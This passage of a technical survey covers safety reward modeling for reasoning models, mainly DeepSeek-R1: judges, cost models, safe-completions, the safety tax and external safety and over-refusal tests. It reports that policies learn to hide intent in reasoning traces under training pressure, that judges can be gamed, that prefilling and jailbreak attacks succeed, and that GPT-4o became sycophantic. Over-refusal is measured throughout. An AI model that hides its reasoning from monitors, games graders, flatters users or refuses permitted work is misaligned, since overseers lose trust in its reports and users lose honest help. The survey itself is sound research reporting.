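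*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics from a model's past mistakes on technical problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rewards from a judge using these rubrics was nearly as accurate as one trained with verifiable rewards, with as little as a fifth of the known answers. The method helps when correct answers are scarce, but it doesn't address taste in writing or advice.

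In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how a policy might exploit a rubric judge. Their policy, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, answers questions about images. For criteria with a definite value, such as a time shown on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge scores the remaining criteria. Across three training sets, this reward beat checking only the final answer by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points. The researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks they report, so the absolute scores are probably a little high. They did not compare either reward with a preference reward.

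Their audit of the judge is more relevant to preference training. On ordinary answers, the judge scored 95.0% of criteria correctly with the comparison program and 95.3% without it. The researchers also wrote answers that deserved no credit. When these answers never reached a conclusion, the judge wrongly gave credit on 11.5% of criteria with the program and 15.1% without it. When they were designed to fool the judge, the rates were 18.0% and 21.2%. Judging by accuracy on ordinary answers alone would therefore have favored the version without the program, which is easier to exploit.

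## Experiments on balancing helpfulness and harmlessness

Someone who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous may be a parent checking a child's medicine, or may be planning an overdose. The most informative answer helps the parent but could harm the other person, while a refusal avoids that harm but leaves the parent without an answer. Both may use the same words, so the policy often can't distinguish them.

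Reward models learn the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness from their labels. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on human comparisons of helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. One test, XSTest, mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The models trained only on harmlessness preferred refusals almost regardless of the request. They ranked the right response first for 98.7% of the requests that called for a refusal, but for only 5.8% of those that called for an answer.

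Training on both kinds of label did not combine the strengths of each. Of the test items that at least one specialised model ranked correctly, the mixed models got 62% right for harmlessness and 57% for helpfulness. This measure is harsh, because a model that always prefers refusals and one that always prefers answers would together get every XSTest item right. But Tanwar and Atanasova also found the conflict inside the networks, where nearly half of the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other. Copying these neurons' activity from the specialised models into a mixed one pushed its scores in opposite directions. All the models came from the small SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families, so larger reward models may balance the two aims better.

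### Combining two scores

A developer with separate scores for helpfulness and safety needs a rule for combining them into one reward. One example uses three answers to the painkiller question, with invented scores from 0 to 1. The refusal gives no information. The careful answer includes the limit on the label, why exceeding it is dangerous and when to call a doctor. The careless answer gives only the harmful amount.

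| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.72 |
| Careless | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.27 |

The careless answer scores highest on helpfulness alone, and the refusal scores highest on safety alone. The careful answer scores highest when the two scores are added or multiplied. In the weighted sum, it wins as long as safety has between one seventh and seven eighths of the total weight, so the exact weights hardly matter here.

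The weights matter more if the policy hasn't yet written a careful answer, because GRPO compares only the answers in its group. The careless answer scores higher than the refusal under both the sum and the product. With a weighted sum, the refusal scores higher only if safety has more than 53% of the weight. A developer who wants refusal as the fallback could instead discard every answer below some safety threshold and pick the most helpful of the rest.

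Multiplying scores also requires a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Adding 10 to all three helpfulness scores leaves the sums in the same order, but the products become 10.1, 9.72 and 3.27, so the refusal ranks first.

DeepSeek used neither rule for R1, since each general prompt received only one of the two scores. The careless answer to the painkiller question would score highest if the question was in the helpfulness dataset, and the refusal would score highest if it was in the safety dataset. No single prompt rewarded R1 for being both helpful and safe, though safety training on one question may make the policy more careful on another.

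Some 2026 methods also split the reward by type of prompt. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), GPT-4o rewards refusals of malicious requests and helpfulness on benign ones. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to any safe answer, unless it refuses a benign request, and 0 to everything else. These rules discourage blanket refusal, but someone first has to label each prompt as harmful or benign. If the painkiller question is labelled harmful, *DeShortcut-Align* favours the refusal, while *Self-ReSET* gives the refusal and the careful answer the same reward.

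### Separate reward and cost models

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) treated safety as a limit on the policy and maximised helpfulness within it. They asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or harmful. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-harmful labels. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, which rankings alone leave undetermined, so that a cost above zero means harmful and a cost below zero means safe.

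Separating the questions also made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda\geq 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, *J*_R is the average helpfulness score and *J*_C is the average cost plus a safety margin. The multiplier λ sets how much a harmful answer counts against the policy. While *J*_C is above zero, λ rises and training concentrates on safety. Once it falls below zero, λ shrinks and training turns back towards helpfulness.

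Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive method, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in newer Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, using weights from 0.2 to 0.8. Methods that maximized harmlessness usually lost a lot of helpfulness, while a slightly lower harmlessness score allowed much more helpfulness.

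Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from Dai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated its answers as more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the adaptive penalty alone, because the researchers also collected new labels each round and, from the second round, added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

They also tried using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, which reduced harm much less than the full cost model did. DeepSeek trained R1's safety model only on safe-or-unsafe labels, so this result suggests that adding comparisons of which of two answers is more harmful might have helped. The evidence is weak because the experiment used PPO and an older, much smaller model.

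The limit in Safe RLHF applies to the average cost. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so a policy can meet a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is clearly harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets the limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO has the same goal but uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method leaves the policy unchanged and balances the two scores during generation.

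### A judge with written rules

A judge can also work from a document that sets out what is allowed. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company describes how it taught its o-series reasoning models to apply written safety specifications:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It inserts the relevant specification into the model's instructions, gives it safety-related prompts and collects the reasoning traces and answers.
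3. A judge that has the specification filters these examples.
4. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the rest, so the model learns to recall the rules in its trace.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same judge supplying a reward.

Earlier methods, such as constitutional AI, used written principles to produce labels, and the trained model had to infer the rules from those labels. Here the model also learns the text of the rules. In one published example, a user sends an encoded request for untraceable payment methods. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, works out which rule applies and then refuses.

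OpenAI found that o1 did better than GPT-4o both at refusing disguised malicious requests and at answering harmless ones on XSTest. Since o1 is also a stronger reasoner, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a version of the method cut covert actions by o3 from 13% to 0.4% of tests, though part of the drop may have come from o3 recognising more often that it was being tested.

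A written specification makes the rule on painkillers explicit. It could allow answers to state the dose limits on the label and the symptoms of overdose but forbid advice on causing harm, so the judge would not have to infer what annotators meant by "safe". But if the specification says to refuse every question about dangerous doses, a judge that applies it perfectly will reward unhelpful answers.

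### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI later replaced the choice between complying and refusing with safe-completions. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show why with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the request that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although the information would have been equally dangerous in either answer.

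Their method, *safe-completions*, multiplies two scores for the final answer:

$$r = h \times s$$

The safety score *s* is 1 for an answer that complies with the specification, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for minor ones. The helpfulness score *h* can be high because the answer does what the user asked, or because it supports the user's wellbeing and underlying goals in another way, for example with a clear explanation and a safer alternative. A bare refusal to the painkiller question has *h* = 0.1. If a better refusal explains the concern and gives the number of a poison helpline, *h* might rise to 0.5, and with *s* = 1 the reward would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Training therefore favors helpful refusals over bare ones when the policy can't answer.

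OpenAI also changed what counts as unsafe. Its rules for illicit behaviour used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and now depend on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. A broad overview of how car thieves work is therefore now acceptable, but the model should still refuse if the user states an intent to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. The versions had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, and differed only in whether the safety training taught refusals or safe-completions. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion version was safer where the user's intent was unclear and about as safe elsewhere, except for a small decline on openly malicious requests for illicit help. The researchers suggest that these extra failures were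 mostly less severe.

Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and ambiguous requests. On malicious requests, it rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, partly because a bare refusal gets the lowest score and an answer with safety advice gets a higher one.

Human reviewers provide a better check because they judged the answers without seeing OpenAI's rules. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained answers. The share rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for safe completion. Reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5, which also did better than o3, although the two models differ in many other ways.

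This experiment is the clearest evidence that a policy can become more helpful without becoming less safe when each answer receives a score for both. It doesn't show that multiplying the two scores is the best way to combine them, because it changed the training examples and the definition of an unsafe answer along with the reward, and it didn't test adding the scores.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) has the same aim but doesn't change the policy's weights. It adjusts the policy's internal activations during generation, so that the policy still refuses the same requests but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

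### The safety tax

Safety training can also damage reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One dataset had a short, fixed reasoning trace before each refusal, and the other, drawn from the public SafeChain dataset, had long traces. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts and the percentage accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and general mathematics (MATH500).

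| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 |
| With short refusals | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 |
| With long-trace refusals | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 |

Reasoning training had made the model far more harmful. The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but left the model worse at every reasoning test than before reasoning training. The long traces lowered reasoning accuracy less, but also prevented fewer harmful answers. Results on two other 32-billion-parameter models were broadly similar, except that for one, LIMO, the long traces cut GPQA accuracy by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

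Part of the loss probably comes from the form of the data, because five passes over examples with the same short trace teach a model to end its reasoning early on any subject. The earlier paper that introduced SafeChain found that training on it could even improve reasoning on some tests, so the size of the loss depends on the setup.

Huang and colleagues modelled their two stages on R1's training, but they used imitation with no reward model, and their safety stage contained no reasoning problems. DeepSeek kept rewarding correct answers in R1's last stage, and R1's AIME and Codeforces results rose. The loss of reasoning ability that Huang and colleagues found is therefore a risk of safety training without reasoning problems, and it is weak evidence about preference rewards as DeepSeek used them.

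*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the safety tax, the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. They include shorter safety traces, data that prompts a model to use safety knowledge it already has, and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier remedies reduced the tax but that a slight loss remained.

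Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together and use a one-sided form of gradient surgery, which corrects the safety gradient when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient but never corrects the reasoning gradient. If reasoning calls for a change of (2, 0) and safety for (−1, 1), the rule turns the safety change into (0, 1), and the total is (2, 1). Reasoning improves as much as it would have without safety training, but safety gets slightly worse on this step because the uncorrected reasoning change works partly against it. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by selecting the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient. The mathematical guarantee for reasoning covers only small steps and the kind of reasoning problems in the training data.

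Sun and colleagues report better safety and less over-refusal without loss of general reasoning, in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, also avoided most of the loss in reasoning, without such a correction. They used reinforcement learning on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 benign prompts that tend to trigger refusals. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a later version of R1 rose from 85.4% to 86.3% on the school mathematics test GSM8K and from 61.0% to 61.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Both tests are easier than AIME, on which Huang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell by two thirds after training on short refusals.

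### Rewarding the reasoning trace

R1's safety model scored both the reasoning trace and the answer, to catch harmful content in either, while OpenAI's safe-completions method scored only the answer. Zhou and colleagues measured how often a model gives a safe answer after an unsafe trace, or the reverse. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, this happened in 26.2% of responses from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, but never for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 2.6% to 33.2% under *prefilling*, an attack in which the attacker writes the opening of the trace, as anyone running an open-weight model can do.

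The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with several safety rewards. Their full reward for a harmful prompt was

$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{trace}}\,R_{\text{aware}}+\tfrac12\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

Two of the terms score the safety of the trace and the answer. The third, *R*_aware, is higher when the sentence that identifies the harm and redirects the reasoning away from it comes earlier in the trace. The table gives results as percentages.

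| Reward | Safe answers, prefilled | Trace and answer agree, prefilled | Safe answers, ordinary | Trace and answer agree, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.9 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| Answer only | 99.4 | 70.9 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| Trace only | 99.4 | 84.4 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| Full reward | 97.4 | 85.3 | 95.4 | 96.4 |

On ordinary prompts, rewarding only the answer improved the trace almost as much as the full reward did, and it produced slightly safer answers. Scoring the trace helped mainly when the start of the trace was prefilled. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so it had a reason to score the traces, but a developer who controls the start of every trace would gain little from doing so.

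A policy can also raise the early-recognition term by padding the trace after it recognises the harm. The term equals 1 minus the share of the trace that comes before the first sentence recognising the harm. If four sentences come first in a trace of 20, the score is 0.8, and padding the same trace to 200 sentences raises it to 0.98. The judge that looked for such sentences during training also helped measure the result, so a policy that learned to score well with that judge would look better than it was.

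One argument against scoring the trace is that developers use it to find out what a model is doing. If training penalizes a policy for writing down a harmful plan, the policy can earn more reward by dropping the plan, or by keeping it and writing something else. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that traces are informative partly because training normally doesn't penalize a model for what it thinks there. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, reports an OpenAI experiment in which models learned to hide their intent when training put enough pressure on their reasoning. BlueDot's *Deliberative alignment* gives a similar warning about reinforcement learning on reasoning.

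Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that traces can become obfuscated under this kind of pressure, but their measure can't detect it. The measure counts a trace as safe when harmless text hides a harmful intention, and if the answer is safe too, the trace and answer appear to agree perfectly.

Penalising dangerous instructions in a visible trace removes the harm itself, but penalising a trace for considering whether to comply removes a warning sign and may leave the tendency to comply intact. R1's safety model scored whole responses as safe or unsafe, so it may have had both effects. R1's preference training was short, which limited the pressure on the traces, but DeepSeek does not report a measure of how informative they were before and after.

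*One Model, Two Modes* (2026) uses a more targeted design for models that handle images and text. It rewards the answer's tokens based on the answer alone, and the trace's tokens based on the trace and answer together. In R1's version of GRPO, every token shares one advantage, so a harmful trace lowers the probability of the safe refusal that follows it. Separate rewards avoid this problem, but training still optimizes the trace directly.

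Developers can also apply that pressure by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research warns that a later model could inherit concealed reasoning if its developer begins its training on such traces. R1's family of models has already supplied traces for training other models. The long safety traces in SafeChain, which Huang and colleagues used, came from a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

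## Tests of released models

DeepSeek has replaced R1 several times since January 2025, so the results for R1 don't describe its current models. But the long safety report in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, together with outside tests, lets readers compare what the training was meant to do with how the finished model behaved.

### DeepSeek's own safety tests

For its *DeepSeek-R1* safety report, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. They cover discrimination, illegal activity, harm to people, and ethics. GPT-4o labeled each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection. A safe response answers the question, acknowledges the risk and adds suitable cautions. An unsafe response breaks the standards, and a rejection is a bare or irrelevant refusal. DeepSeek compared a sample of these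 labels with human assessments and found over 95% agreement.

DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 with and without the filter its chat service uses. The filter searches each exchange for listed keywords and sends any exchange that contains one to V3, which checks the response against 11 written standards. The service can then withdraw the response. The results for other companies' models reflect any filters those companies apply. People who run R1 themselves get no filter unless they build one.

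In the table, the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two from 100%.

| Model | Unsafe (%) | Refused (%) | Safe answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 |
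| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8 | 5.4 | 80.8 |

The filter lowered R1's unsafe rate by 16.7 percentage points and raised its refusal rate by 21.7 points. If the filter did nothing but withdraw responses, the other 5 points of the increase in refusals were safe answers, nearly a quarter of everything it withdrew.

A model can be as safe as another while refusing far fewer questions. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar unsafe rates, but o1 refused half the questions and Claude refused fewer than one in 25. An unsafe rate means little without the refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero.

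The single score from DeepSeek's multilingual safety test doesn't separate safe answers from refusals. The company translated its questions into 50 languages and gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and 0 for an unsafe answer. R1 scored 74.2% of the possible points without DeepSeek's filter and 85.9% with it. A model that refused every question would have scored 80%, more than R1, V3 or GPT-4o scored without the filter.

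Without the filter, R1 gave a higher share of unsafe responses than V3 on illegal activity (28.9% against 17.3%) and harm to people (32.5% against 17.5%), but about the same share on discrimination (19.7% against 20.3%). DeepSeek writes that R1 handles illegal activity exceptionally well, but that is true only with the filter, which lowered R1's unsafe rate in that category to 6.6%.

The 160 ethics questions deal with family, marriage, school and work. R1 refused only one, and 16.9% of its responses were unsafe. Claude refused just as rarely, but only 7.5% of its responses were unsafe. o1 refused 34.4% of the questions, and 8.8% of its responses were still unsafe. These figures measure whether a response met DeepSeek's standards, not whether the advice was wise. DeepSeek published no separate score for medical advice. Its filter forbids false or harmful medical advice, and one of the public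 benchmarks it used includes misleading medical advice among 61 types of risk, but neither shows how well R1 would answer an ordinary question about a child's fever.

### The HarmBench gap

R1 scored within a few points of its rivals on most of the public safety benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, but it scored lower on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Without the filter, R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 when the judge could see its reasoning trace and 58.0 when the trace was hidden. V3 scored 67.0, and o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with their own filters, scored 84.0 and 83.3.

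DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 does not refuse a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", and HarmBench counts that as unsafe. Such questions could also explain why hiding the trace helped so much, since a model may write out lyrics in its reasoning but leave them out of its answer. Hiding the trace changed R1's score by about one point at most on the other five benchmarks, so the large gap seems specific to HarmBench.

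Lyrics probably do not explain the whole shortfall. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 questions, where intellectual property is only one of many topics, R1 gave more unsafe responses than V3 on both illegal activity and harm to people. A HarmBench score without the copyright questions would have settled the matter, but DeepSeek did not publish one.

The low score with the trace visible also raises doubts about R1's safety reward model, which read the trace as well as the answer. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek's labelling guidelines did not treat song lyrics as unsafe, so the reward model was not trained to penalise them. The short training may also have contributed.

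### Independent tests of R1

Outside researchers disagreed about whether R1 was safer than V3. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two with OpenAI's o3-mini on three tests, using GPT-4o as the judge. One test, AirBench, has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, and the other two concern cybersecurity. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

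| Test | R1 | V3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 51.6 | 38.8 | 70.1 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 7.4 | 14.6 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6 | 82.2 | 95.4 |

R1 was safer than V3 on the broad test but less safe on both technical tests, so their ranking depends on which questions a tester asks. A single average would mostly reflect the mix of topics. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and suggests that R1 did not receive extensive safety training.

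Unsafe responses also vary in how useful they are to someone with bad intentions. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues used two existing reward models to score the helpfulness of responses to AirBench questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. The reasoning models' responses scored higher, so choosing by helpfulness score alone would have favoured the more dangerous answer, as in the painkiller example. Zhou and colleagues also found that R1's traces were less safe than its final answers on most of the tests, so the problem is not limited to HarmBench.

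In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta and Ugarte (2025) ran 1,260 test prompts and found that 12% of responses from "DeepSeek-R1" were unsafe, compared with 1.2% from o3-mini. They tested the 70-billion-parameter version, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's outputs. That model never went through R1's preference training, so the 12% is very weak evidence about R1's reward models.

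R1's successors improved only slightly at first. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested models on 120 harmful prompts, with lower scores being better. R1-0528, the May 2025 update, scored 30.0%, and the March 2025 version of V3 scored 30.8%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 28.3% without reasoning and 26.7% with it. OpenAI's o3 scored 5.8% and GPT-5-mini 4.2%.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 in September 2025. When testers tried to bypass the models' safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI's results call for caution because it presented the work as a contest between American and "adversary" AI, but DeepSeek also found that R1 was vulnerable to such attempts. In DeepSeek's test, 85.9% of R1's responses were unsafe without the filter. Adding the filter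 reduced this to 4.3%, with R1 refusing 87.3% of the time.

### Measuring over-refusal

R1 refused few harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues gave it the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and it answered 96.0% of them fully, compared with 98.0% for V3 and 92.8% for o3-mini. In one of the remaining cases, R1 was asked why purple carrots should not get visas to enter the US and replied with a statement about China's support for equality. XSTest covers only over-refusal of safe prompts that sound dangerous. DeepSeek also blamed refusals for R1's lower accuracy on Chinese factual questions, which do not sound dangerous in that way.

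Tests of this kind now provide little information about new models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. The models answered nearly every prompt in the older over-refusal collections. About half of Opus 5's refusals came from a separate classifier rather than the model, so even an accurate count of refusals can be a poor measure of what a model learned in training.

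Refusals are also hard to count accurately. Jordan used two AI judges and labelled 100 responses by hand to check them. When the judges agreed with each other, they matched the human label 91% of the time, and in seven of the eight errors they had counted an answer as refused or incomplete. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models often responded to dangerous prompts by pointing the user to sources of support, which the classifier counted as engaging with the request. A model trained to give helpful safe answers, as in OpenAI's safe-completions, can therefore look less safe on a test that counts only plain refusals as safe.

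Biology research is a harder test because the safe and risky requests look much more alike. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. Within each set, the task stays the same but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a serious pathogen, then to one from a tightly regulated organism or a toxin. In May 2026 they tested 19 models, including R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

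A high refusal rate on these prompts does not mean that a model is good at recognising danger. Weidener and colleagues measured that with Youden's *J*, which can be written as

$$J = \text{share of risky requests refused} - \text{share of harmless requests refused}$$

A model that refuses 95% of both risky and harmless requests has a *J* of 0, and one that refuses all the risky requests and none of the harmless ones has a *J* of 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It was no better at detecting risky requests, so the drop came from refusing more harmless ones. It is debatable whether models should refuse even the requests with the riskiest targets, because a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

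Many refusals in this test probably came from outside the model's weights. Of the refusals from Anthropic's service, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that a rule in the service caused them, not case-by-case reasoning by the model. They also tried four other versions of the general instructions that precede each request, on 36 of the prompts. The refusal rates of R1 and two other non-Anthropic models changed by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points, so R1's refusal rate depends partly on the tester's instructions.

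### Safeguards in 2026 models

In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes a test it built that rewards a model for refusing dangerous requests and answering safe ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining the model's own training with outside filters.

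CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but never refused when it worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the US models. A joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, published by CAISI, similarly found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development.

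One possible reason is that safety training mostly uses single requests and answers, where the harmful purpose is visible. An agent's task may have many technical steps, none of which looks malicious alone. Neither evaluation tests this explanation. Agents may also do such work for legitimate security research.

CAISI ran the US models with their companies' filters switched on, but it ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers. Part of the US models' advantage may come from the filters, so the results are a fair comparison of what the public can obtain but not of training methods.

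There is less public evidence about DeepSeek's own recent designs. V4 learned from rubric scores that it gave itself, so safety results would be especially useful, but DeepSeek's model card for V4 contains none. In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of V4 Pro's capability and cost. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request but almost none when testers tried to bypass its safeguards.

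V4 Pro's perfect record on direct requests can't be compared with R1's 25.2% unsafe rate to calculate an improvement, because the two tests used different kinds of questions. FAR.AI's test of V4 Pro concentrated on weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks. DeepSeek's test of R1 included questions about prejudice and family disputes, where refusing is rarely the best response and it is less obvious what counts as unsafe.

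### Why the reward model's effect is hard to see

Comparing R1 with V3 is the closest thing available to a test of R1's preference training, because both models started from the same base. But R1 also had long reasoning training, and V3 had its own preference training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of R1's preference rewards.

Training on reasoning data alone can make a model less safe, as it did with s1.1-32B and the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, a Llama model trained on R1's outputs without a reward model. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, this version gave safe responses 46.0% of the time on AirBench, compared with 52.9% for the original Llama, and 43.2% of the time on misuse of a code interpreter, compared with 70.4%. Some of R1's own unsafe behaviour could therefore have come from its reasoning training, and the safety reward model may have prevented it from being worse.

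Whether a model reasons before answering seems to matter less than how it was trained. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning switched on and off. Their refusal rates changed by at most 1.5 points. V3.1's FlagEval scores in its two modes, 28.3% and 26.7%, differ by two prompts out of 120. Each comparison changes only the mode of a given model, which isolates the effect of reasoning but provides no evidence about the rewards used in training.

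The stage-by-stage results for R1 include no safety scores. DeepSeek could have measured how much the last stage changed safety by running the 1,120 questions on R1 Dev3, the model it already had from just before that stage. To isolate the effect of the safety reward model, it would also have needed to run the last stage again with the same prompts but no safety reward, and to test both resulting models without the filter.

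Comparisons between different companies' models are even less informative. o1 and R1 have different base models, training data, safety rules and filters, and OpenAI has not published enough about o1 for outsiders to estimate how much each difference affects the results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The update, which changed the model's reward signals, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI had to withdraw the update.

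OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety, agreement with its written rules and whether users liked the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the button data probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

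An example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. The numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.5. On a new signal for user approval, they score 0.4 and 0.9. If the new signal has a weight of 0.4, the honest reply still has the higher total, 0.96 to 0.86. Adding another signal with the same scores and weight brings the totals to 1.12 and 1.22, so training now favours flattery.

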